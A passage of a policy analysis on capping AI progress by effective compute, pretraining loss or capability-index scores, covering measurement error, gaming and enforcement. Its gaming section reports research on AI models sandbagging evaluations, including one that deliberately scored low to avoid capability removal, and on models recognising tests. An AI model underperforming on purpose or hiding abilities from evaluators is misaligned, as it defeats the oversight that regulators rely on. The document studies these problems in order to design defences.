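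Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total of 3,360x depends on the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by changing that gap by 25% in each direction. When they held the curve in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they didn't, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million.

Benchmark scores are no easier to convert. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is that one point on the public Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about 28% more compute. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score is 6.5 points wide, so the top of the interval implies five times as much effective compute as the bottom. This range does not include uncertainty in the conversion rate itself. The paper assumes the rate is the same at every scale because its researchers lacked the data to test this.

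A regulator can keep these errors manageable by training reference models close to the size of the limit and by setting the limit in loss or points. Using a reference model of 3 × 10^24 FLOP to convert a limit of 10^25 FLOP is fairly safe, but using models of 10^19 FLOP would be little better than guessing.

### Experiments that would narrow the range

Epoch AI would like to see experiments like Gundlach and colleagues' run at larger scales, with data and post-training included. They could be much larger, since the final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, chips that were already several generations old. Tuning the LSTMs more carefully at every size would also help, because a better-tuned LSTM could have a steeper curve, which would make the transformer's advantage look less dependent on scale.

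The most useful next step would probably be to repeat Patel and Han's crossed design with larger models. Training every pairing of four recipes and four datasets at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would take 48 runs. Renting the chips would cost about $120,000 at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used. Adding runs at 10^23 FLOP would cost another $1.1 million, still small compared with a leading lab's budget. Researchers could score every model on benchmarks and on its loss over several unrelated texts. The results would show whether gains from data fade as models grow, and how often a loss-based measure misses those gains.

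Companies could answer Davidson's question with models they may already have. Each would train a model with its newest recipe at the previous year's scale and publish how much compute the older recipe would have needed to match it. Repeating this at two or three smaller sizes would show how quickly the multiplier changes with scale. Davidson wants companies to publish such data to help judge the chance of an intelligence explosion, but a regulator could also use it to set a growth cap.

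The largest gap is in post-training, where Forethought finds no study that relates the gain from reinforcement learning to compute the way pretraining studies do. Reinforcement learning seems to work poorly on models below a certain size, because a weak model rarely succeeds at a task and so gives the training little to reinforce. Researchers could test this relationship by applying one fixed post-training procedure to base models of several sizes, then varying the procedure on the same base models. They would also need to measure how far the new skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and Forethought knows of no accepted way to do that.

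## Whether developers could game the measure

Uncertain conversion rates would be a problem for a regulator even if every developer reported honestly. But a cap also gives developers a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, because a developer whose models score low can keep training after its rivals have to stop. Most precautions in AI testing guard against exaggeration, since AI companies normally compete for high scores.

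By Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan doesn't think this requires deliberate cheating. A developer with two equally good ways to train a model will naturally prefer the one that leaves more room under the limit.

### Tokenizers and loss per byte

Developers usually report loss per token, which falls when a tokenizer cuts the same text into more pieces. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that this would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because it uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A comparison that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look significantly closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. Manheim objects that a company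 acting in good faith wouldn't leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

The adjustment is indeed easy. A byte is a fixed unit of computer storage, about one letter of English text, and the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

loss per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / number of bytes

Take a text of 1,000 bytes and two imaginary developers:

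| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token (bits) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Loss on the whole text (bits) | 200 | 208 |
| Loss per byte (bits) | 0.200 | 0.208 |

A limit of 0.70 bits per token would block B's model and permit A's, although A's is the better predictor. Developers could also easily evade the limit by using longer tokens. If A did this, so that the text came to 200 tokens and the model still needed 200 bits, the loss per token would rise to 1.00 with no change in ability, while the loss per byte would stay at 0.200.

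O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, counts tokenizers and vocabulary size among the practical problems that rule out perplexity as a threshold. Measuring per byte answers most of that objection, but tokenization still has a small effect, because most texts can be split into tokens in several ways and the usual calculation counts only the probability the model gave to one of them.

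Differences between tokenizers also can't explain most of the gap between the two companies' published losses, which are 0.237 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If the models predict text about equally well, tokenizers could explain the whole gap only if Anthropic's split the same text into more than three times as many tokens as OpenAI's. Faisal notes that each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

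### Test text and training methods

A developer who chooses the test text can pick text that its models predict poorly, or leave similar text out of the training data. OpenAI's series uses code from the company's own codebase, which nobody else can check. A broad test is harder to game this way, since Ivanov found that losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as well as losses on mixtures.

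Even a fair text leaves ways to raise the loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, since a writer can nearly always find another word. But if it gives Z a probability of zero, its error on the first Z in the test text is −log₂ 0, which is infinite, and so is its perplexity. (In practice a model would give Z a tiny probability instead of zero, and the loss would be very large but finite.)

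Any auditor would notice a missing letter. Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions, which wouldn't need to affect much of the text. For example, 1% of the tokens in a test might depend on some unimportant formatting habit. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/1,024 in those places instead of 1/2, its loss there rises from 1 bit to 10, which adds 0.09 bits to its average loss. In the earlier worked example, the new model had a loss of 0.900 and an effective compute of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeded the allowance by 70%. With a loss of 0.990, its effective compute would appear to be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about an eighth of the allowance.

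Changes in training are harder to judge, because developers often have good reasons for them. Kaplan mentions several that could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model:

- Training adjusts the parameters in smaller and smaller steps toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that schedule, for example by leaving some of the small steps until later.
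- A developer could add a second goal to pretraining, so that the model no longer concentrates entirely on the next token.
- Text diffusion models refine a whole passage together instead of writing it one token at a time. They have no directly comparable next-token loss, and the usual calculation gives only an upper estimate.

Larsen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about models that learn to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps. They admit that it may be "genuinely quite unclear" what counts as gaming. A rule against changing the training objective would block a legitimate area of research, but without one, a developer could claim that almost any change was for research.

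### Benchmarks

The familiar way to game a benchmark is contamination, where the training data includes the test questions or their answers, which inflates scores. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this might show up in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would suggest that the model had learned the faulty answers along with the correct ones. The best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

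Under a cap, contamination hurts the developer, because a model that has memorized the test answers uses up more of the allowance without being more useful. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to keep test questions out of their training data. They could also use contamination as an excuse, claiming that a model over the limit had merely seen the questions before. To check that claim, an evaluator would need fresh questions of the same difficulty.

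Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the bigger worry. The crudest kind is easy to spot. On a test with four options per question, random guessing should score about 25%, so a score of 10% would show that the model could recognize the right answers well enough to avoid them. An index such as the ECI makes crude sandbagging harder still, because scores on different benchmarks have to be consistent with each other. By the index's equation, a model with a capability of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If it dropped 20 points on each, the first score would suggest a capability of 140 and the second nearly 146. Such a mismatch would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, since models that aren't sandbagging also do better on some benchmarks than the equation predicts.

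A developer can also get a low score by testing the model badly, without making it answer wrongly. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation, meaning how much effort goes into the prompts, tools and surrounding software. For the start of 2026, it predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% for the best agents. A developer could submit results from the weaker setup and truthfully describe it as standard.

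Refusals have a similar effect. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argues that the UK AI Security Institute seemed to have had very shallow access to that model before its release. An evaluator with such access may miss dangerous abilities that users later bring out, because users have more time and better techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

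#### Evidence that models can recognize tests and underperform

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how well models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Models have improved a good deal since then. In a passage that Manheim quotes, Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of evaluation and training as loss falls.

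In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) tested what amounts to a small capability cap. They gave models an arithmetic test along with documents explaining that a score above 50% would trigger training to remove the skill. Although nobody had told it to do badly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of the answers right, compared with 99% when the documents rewarded good performance.

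This matters for enforcement because a model could sandbag without its developer's knowledge. In that case, an auditor who searched the company's code and messages for a plan to cheat would not find one.

#### The cost of a low score

Kaplan argues that loss is nevertheless easier to game than a capability score, because a worse loss does a developer almost no harm. Neither its customers nor its staff care about pretraining loss as such. To lower its ECI score, a company must either make its product worse and lose sales, or misreport the result, which auditors can catch more easily.

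The argument works well for products on sale but is much weaker for internal models. A company that advertises one score and reports a much lower one to the regulator will have to explain the difference, and customers can run the benchmarks themselves. But a company could keep its best model for its own research and give the evaluator a handicapped copy without losing any customers.

### The reference recipe and the size of the test

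Converting a loss or a score to FLOP gives a developer further ways to look weaker. The simplest is to compare a new model with an unusually good reference. In the worked example, the reference curve was L = 0.6 + 100·C^(−0.1). Suppose that the developer is responsible for the reference family and tunes it with great care, so that the constant falls from 100 to 95. The new model's effective compute becomes

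(95/0.3)^10 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 40% less than before, and the model now roughly meets the allowance of 10^25. The developer could also defend its choice, since researchers generally consider a badly tuned baseline a fault.

A developer's reported effective compute also depends on the size of the training runs in which it measures its efficiency multiplier. Davidson's hypothetical mixture of experts has a multiplier that rises from 1.1 in small runs to four in large ones. A developer that trained it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would report 5.5 × 10^24 in effective compute if it used the multiplier from small runs, well within an allowance of 10^25. The total would be nearly 2 × 10^25 with a multiplier close to the large-scale figure.

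Developers could also game a growth cap if it starts from each developer's own level. A developer that overstates its effective compute by half in the first year gets an allowance 50% too large in every later year. Developers would therefore want to overstate their effective compute just before the cap began and understate it afterwards.

Most of these tricks depend on the developer doing the calculation, so they would fail if a regulator trained the reference family and tested each finished model itself. The developer would then have to manipulate the loss or the benchmark score.

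### Defences

A third party could keep a test set private, which would make it hard for developers to sabotage a model on particular passages or train it on particular questions. Ivanov's project shows on a small scale how to build such a set for measuring loss. It used nine datasets, all from after the models' training data ended. Copyright prevented Ivanov from publishing the scraped text, which would be an advantage for a test set meant to stay private.

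Keeping the test text secret doesn't solve every problem. To measure loss, the evaluator needs the probabilities that the pretrained model gives to each token, so either the company must give the evaluator access to a very valuable model, or the evaluator must run the text on the company's computers, where staff might see it. The evaluator would also have to replace the text as newer models trained on newer data, then rerun the reference models on the new text to keep the scale constant. Secrecy also doesn't protect against a handicap that affects text in general, such as one triggered by the letter Z, because any long English text contains that letter.

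*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests benchmarking models on problems that nobody has solved yet. No answers exist to leak, so a correct solution is convincing evidence of ability. This helps with contamination but not with sandbagging, because evaluators would expect a weaker model to fail on open problems.

Auditors inside the company could look for the causes of a suspicious result. Larsen and colleagues want them to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to host could also check that the model under test is the one the company uses. Compute audits would help reveal any other model. The public would mostly have to trust their findings, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic redacted in October.

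An evaluator can also train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. With the model that avoids Z, a short period of training on ordinary text would probably restore the letter and bring the loss back down. The best evidence on this approach comes from models that researchers handicapped on purpose:

- Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the full ability. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations. They warn that elicitation may be unreliable without good demonstrations.
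- In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues set one team to make some of five models underperform and another to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably. Tests that looked only at outputs failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly. Further training did recover full performance from the sandbagging models, with a single correct demonstration, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

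For a cap, recovering a hidden ability matters more than proving that a developer hid it. A regulator could apply the same extra training to every model and set the limit on the result, so it wouldn't matter much that the training also improved models whose developers had hidden nothing. A harder problem is that good demonstrations to train on may not exist for tasks beyond what human experts can do. Larsen and colleagues also worry that a company could train a model on data that worsens its perplexity in a way that is hard to undo.

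The last defence is to use several measures at once, as Kaplan proposes. Flagging models whose loss is suspiciously high for their benchmark score could catch honest developers, since o3 would have looked suspicious beside GPT-4.5 for legitimate reasons. It would be safer to block any model that exceeds either limit. A developer would then have to disguise both its pretrained model and its finished one, though each extra limit increases the chance of blocking a harmless model.

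### Whether loss is unusually easy to manipulate

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, calls perplexity "very Goodhartable" and thinks a developer could surely increase it easily while only trivially hurting the capabilities the developer cares about. Manheim replies that a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible metrics, but concedes that a developer could intentionally sabotage it on a given dataset "pretty trivially".

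Both can be right, since Stein-Perlman judges perplexity on its own and Manheim compares it with the alternatives. If developers measure their own loss, Stein-Perlman's objection seems decisive, because the methods Kaplan lists cost little and several would pass as ordinary research. Larsen and colleagues share the concern, but they consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

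Manheim's position becomes more plausible if an outsider first retrains the model, then measures its loss per byte on private text. A pretrained model gives a probability for each token, with no reasoning budget or tools to adjust and no refusals to work around, so an evaluator has fewer things to check than with a benchmark. Kaplan's point about lost customers probably still makes a capability score harder to fake than loss for a product on sale, but loss may well be harder to fake for an internal model.

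An auditing game like Taylor and colleagues' could test whether developers can game the measure. One team would try to raise a model's loss as far as possible without lowering its benchmark scores after post-training. A second team, with access to the code and a fixed budget for retraining, would try to bring the loss back down. Repeating the exercise with benchmark scores in place of loss would show which measure is harder to manipulate. Small open-weight models would be enough for a first attempt.

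## Whether the limit would keep its meaning and could be applied before training

Even if auditors could keep every developer honest, a limit would need a scale that means the same thing from year to year, and a regulator would need a figure for each model early enough to act on it. Raw FLOP meets both needs well, because the definition of an operation doesn't change and developers can calculate the number of operations before training. Every measure of performance has trouble meeting at least one of these needs.

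### How a reference family ages

A regulator can use a reference family to measure a new model's effective compute accurately as long as the two are close in scale. If nothing holds developers back, the gap soon becomes large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 26-fold annual growth in effective compute at the frontier. At that rate, the best models would have 100,000 times the effective compute of the largest reference model after about three and a half years. With a gap that large, a small error in the exponent of the reference curve can change the measured effective compute threefold.

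The reference models would become outdated more slowly under a fixed ceiling, because legal models would stay below it and the regulator could train a reference model right at it. Under a growth cap, the regulator would have to keep training larger reference models with an increasingly outdated recipe. If the limit starts at 10^25 FLOP and doubles each year, a reference model at the limit would take 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP after five years, which would cost about $220 million at 2024 chip rental prices. Developers using up-to-date methods could match that model for a fraction of the cost.

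A new method may also achieve something the old recipe couldn't with any amount of compute. On the reference curve from the earlier example, L = 0.6 + 100·C^(−0.1), a loss of 0.70 corresponds to 10^30 FLOP and a loss of 0.61 to 10^40, far more than all the world's chips could perform. At 0.60 the effective compute is infinite, and at 0.59 the equation has no solution. In theory no model can get below the true irreducible loss, but a fitted estimate of it partly reflects the limits of the recipe, so a new method might get below the estimate. For example, if the reference models can read only 2,000 tokens at a time, they can't use a clue from 10,000 tokens earlier, however large they are.

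Davidson ran into this problem after describing a paradigm shift that brings massive progress without much growth in effective compute. A reader objected that this was impossible by definition, because if capabilities have gone up, the compute that the old methods would need to match them has gone up too. The reader wondered whether Davidson meant that the old methods would need infinite compute.

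Davidson replied that the size of the gain depends on the paradigm used to measure it. Suppose each doubling of compute under the new paradigm improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Ten orders of magnitude of effective compute on the old scale would then be only about one on the new scale, and both figures would correctly describe the same models.

This problem is awkward but manageable for a fixed ceiling. A model with infinite effective compute is over the limit, so the regulator blocks it. The problem is worse for a growth cap. If the cap lets effective compute double each year on the old scale, developers using Davidson's hypothetical methods could increase their physical compute by only about 7% a year. If the cap used the new scale, they could double their physical compute each year, which would be a thousandfold annual gain on the old scale. Gains that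 depend on scale cause a milder version of this problem even without a change of paradigm.

### How benchmark scales drift

Benchmarks become outdated faster than reference recipes. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. A saturated test is of little use because further improvement barely changes the score. Under the index's equation, raising a model's index score from 145 to 150 increases its expected ARC-AGI score from 48% to 72%, but going from 160 to 165 increases it only from about 96% to 98%, a difference that a few ambiguous questions could hide.

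The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by adding harder tests and linking them to the old ones. The tests range from WinoGrande and others that became too easy for leading models years ago to the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. But Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so each new result can slightly change the score of a model whose own results haven't changed.

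Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and 153.06 in the September 2026 version. The difference is less than a month of progress at the frontier, but under a cap of 153.5 the model would have gone from illegal to legal without being changed. Some of the difference may come from new statistical methods rather than new data, because Epoch AI has rebuilt the index on a Bayesian model. Barry says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

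The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, set the scale. Epoch AI plans to keep their scores fixed as it adds benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but says in its FAQ that it may revisit them. Other models' scores can change even if the anchors stay fixed. For example, if a refit widened the underlying gap between the two anchors by 5% and changed nothing else, the anchors would keep their scores by definition, but a model at 170 would drop to about 168.

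The anchors have no margin of error, because Epoch AI measures every other model's position relative to them. Margins have grown as the leading models moved beyond GPT-5:

| Model | ECI | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 (anchor) | 0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 6.4 |

Some newer models also have results from fewer tests, so distance from the anchors may not fully explain the uncertainty. But a limit would normally be set at or beyond the frontier, where the scale is least certain.

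### Breaks in the trend

A regulator who sets a growth cap in points also needs to know how fast scores would rise without it. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A cap of 5 points a year would have cut annual growth by about 3 points before April 2024 and by about 10 points after it.

The cause and date of the break are harder to establish than the break itself. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis dates the faster trend from the first reasoning models, in September 2024, and finds a gain of 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning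 models did best. Several curves that bend steadily upward did nearly as well, so the comparison did not establish a growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on a version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated on this setting in reinforcement learning. The other three measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. An index with a different mix of tests might therefore have shown a smaller break. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break harder to detect.

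#### Anthropic's models since late 2025

A second possible break appears in AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic's own estimates, made in the spring, vary widely with where the break is placed. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With a break at Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

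The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that different stories fit it:

- Progress has been about twice as fast since Opus 4.5.
- Scores jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a larger class of model, and then rose about 1.6 times as fast as before.
- The apparent trend is noise, since the margins of error are very large.
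- The index tends to produce straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to new models and developers train models in response to new benchmarks.

Opus 4.7's score gives some support to the second explanation. The model came out just after Mythos Preview but scored only about one point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview scored nearly six points above it. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking this. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently.

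The last explanation would matter most to a regulator, because if the index partly reflects how quickly people write harder tests, a cap of five points a year would limit a mixture of AI progress and test writing. A fixed set of tests would avoid this, but only until models scored near the maximum on it.

### Re-basing and chaining

When a reference family becomes too old, the regulator can train a new one with a current recipe. This re-basing removes the long extrapolation and gives sensible figures for models that the old family couldn't match. But if the number in the law stays the same, re-basing also loosens the limit. If efficiency triples each year, a model with an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP measured against a family two years newer has 9 × 10^25 FLOP measured against the old one. The regulator would have to divide the number by nine to keep the limit equally strict, and developers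 would have a strong incentive to dispute that factor.

Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they measure inflation, because people stop buying some products and start buying others. They replace the basket of goods regularly, price the old and new baskets over the same period, and multiply the changes together. A regulator could chain reference families in the same way. Each year it would train the old and new recipes at overlapping sizes and measure how much more efficient the new one is. The total gain is the product of the links:

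m(total) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Each link compares two similar recipes, so the regulator never has to guess how a very old method would perform at an enormous scale. A chain can even cross a change of paradigm if the two methods' ranges of performance overlap. Such a chain would carry over the level of the limit but not a growth rate, since a doubling on Davidson's new scale is a thousandfold increase on the old one.

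The drawback is that errors accumulate. Suppose that a regulator wants to hold effective compute at 10^25 FLOP and efficiency really triples each year, but every link understates the gain by 10%, giving 2.7x instead of 3x:

| Links | Correct physical allowance (FLOP) | Allowance from the chain (FLOP) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 23% |
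| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^23 | 37% |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 7.0 × 10^22 | 69% |

The most likely errors are all in the same direction. A regulator that measures every link on small models would every year miss gains that appear only at scale. If the errors were random instead, some would cancel, and after five links the allowance would typically be off by about a quarter.

For a fixed ceiling based on loss, the regulator could more simply train one model with the original recipe at exactly 10^25 FLOP, for about $7 million, and keep it. Whenever the test text needs replacing, the regulator would run the old model on the new text, and any model that predicts that text better would be over the limit. This avoids having to multiply links. It works less well for benchmark scores, because the old model's scores would also depend on how well evaluators could still bring out its abilities with newer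 prompts and tools.

### Forecasting the result before a run

Nobody can measure a model's effective compute, loss or benchmark scores before training it, so a regulator who wants to prevent the training has to rely on a forecast.

To predict loss, the developer again uses a scaling law, training several small models with the new recipe, fitting a curve to their losses, and extending it to the planned size. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This is encouraging, though companies are more likely to publicize forecasts that came true.

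A small error in forecasting loss can produce a much larger error in forecasting effective compute. The model in the worked example had a loss of 0.900 after 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If its developer had extrapolated from runs of 10^22 FLOP with an exponent up to 5% too high or too low, the forecast loss would have been between 0.891 and 0.909, an error of at most 1%. The corresponding forecast of effective compute would have been between 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

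#### Why post-training makes it harder

Benchmark scores are much harder to forecast, because they depend on what the developer does after pretraining. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the top score of 130. The trend for non-reasoning models, about 6 points a year, predicted a top score of about 133 in December, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7. By the *Rosetta Stone* conversion, that error of nearly ten points is equivalent to about an elevenfold error in effective compute.

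Measuring loss wouldn't have helped the forecaster, because o1 and GPT-4o had the same loss. Small pilot runs help less than they do in pretraining, because reinforcement learning often achieves little on a small model. The gains also seem to vary by task, given the flat WeirdML trend, so a forecast that is right for mathematics may be wrong for other work.

Post-training has no fixed end, because a developer can return to the same pretrained model months later with better methods. Scores on the public index rose by nearly 12 points in eight months across the three Claude Sonnet models with the same pretraining loss. A forecast made in June 2024 could have been exactly right about the first model and still have badly underestimated what the developer would later achieve with that level of pretraining.

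Measuring the finished model isn't getting easier either. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### Checkpoints and safety margins

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and an evaluator could test these during the run, so a regulator doesn't have to rely on one forecast. If the loss approaches the limit sooner than expected, the developer can stop. This works fairly well in pretraining, because loss falls smoothly and slowly. On a curve like the one in the example, a developer just inside the limit after 90% of the planned compute would finish only about 11% over it in effective compute.

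The main complication is that loss drops further during the small final steps of pretraining, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run doesn't yet show this drop. Evaluators could correct for this by running a copy of the checkpoint through a shortened version of the final stage.

Post-training needs more frequent checks, and each one costs more. dprkay thinks two unnamed models in METR's graph are earlier checkpoints of models that Anthropic later released. If so, AECI rose by 1.6 or 1.7 points between checkpoint and release, with no new pretraining. Such a gain is small compared with the error in a score, but several could take a model well past a limit. To detect them, somebody would have to run a large set of benchmarks each time.

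Developers would need a safety margin because some uncertainty remains. If the loss forecast above is typical, a developer with a limit of 10^25 FLOP should aim for about 7.3 × 10^24 in effective compute, so that the top of the forecast range is still within the limit. That margin seems tolerable. A margin for benchmark scores would have to be far larger. It would take ten points, or nearly nine months of progress at the recent rate, to cover a surprise the size of o1. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer is equivalent to about seven points.

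A regulator could reduce the margin by splitting the decision. Before the run, it would approve a number of FLOP based on the forecast. It would then check loss during pretraining and scores during post-training, with the power to stop either. The developer would know roughly what it could train but would risk paying for a run it couldn't finish.

### Whether a fixed score marks a fixed danger

Keeping the scale steady is worthwhile only if a given level on it corresponds to a given amount of danger. Yudkowsky remarked, in the comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If that is right, a regulator could hold a limit at exactly 0.70 for ten years without knowing what it was preventing.

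In a passage that Manheim quotes, Pachocki expects current methods of auditing models to work less well as loss falls. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models with losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and to look for flaws in the safety arguments for those models before anyone uses them. On that reading, the limit marks where developers' knowledge ends. That makes it a reasonable place to pause and examine models, but it doesn't show that a model with a loss of 0.71 is safe.

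Benchmark scores are somewhat easier to interpret because they are linked to time horizons. But each gain of about five points goes with a doubling of the time horizon, so equal gains in points don't mean equal increases in danger. The same five points could take a model from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, or from one month of work to two. Epoch AI cautions that although the index is linear, other quantities may not scale linearly with it.

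Because an overall score can hide specialized abilities, safety frameworks list the dangerous ones in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through simulated steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures danger much more directly than a loss or an index does, but it is slow to obtain and covers only one threat.

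The danger from a fixed level of capability also changes as tools, chips and defences improve, so a regulator would have to revise even a limit that kept its meaning. Deciding when to raise it could be the hardest part. Commenting on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that even if it is safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that.

### Models found over the limit

Forecasts of performance will sometimes be wrong, and the regulator will then face a finished model that the cap was meant to prevent. Under a cap on performance, this can happen even when the developer did everything right, whereas under a raw FLOP cap it happens only if the developer breaks the rule or miscounts.

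Banning the model's release wouldn't be enough, because the developer could still use the model to speed up its research or to generate training data for a smaller model that stays under the limit. The regulator would also need to restrict internal use, starting the moment training ends because tests take time. A waiting period before any internal use would help.

With a growth cap, the regulator can treat a model that exceeds the limit as one finished too early. If the limit doubles each year and a model is 50% over it, the limit will reach the model's level in about seven months. The developer could keep the model out of use until then, with an outside party controlling access. The developer would lose time but not the whole investment, so it would have less reason to hide the overshoot. It would also have less reason to avoid overshooting, so the regulator might want to add a fine.

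A fixed ceiling has no scheduled increase, so a developer whose model exceeded it would have to keep the model locked up until somebody raised the limit, or delete it. Deletion is safer if someone might steal the model, but auditors would have to confirm that no copies remain. Safety researchers might also want to study the model to learn what lies just beyond the limit, and a regulator could allow that under close supervision.

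Weakening the model is less promising. A developer could train it to score lower, but research on sandbagging suggests that a little further training might restore the hidden ability. Under any of these measures, the developer's staff would still know from the run that the training recipe works, and they could use it again as soon as the limit allowed.
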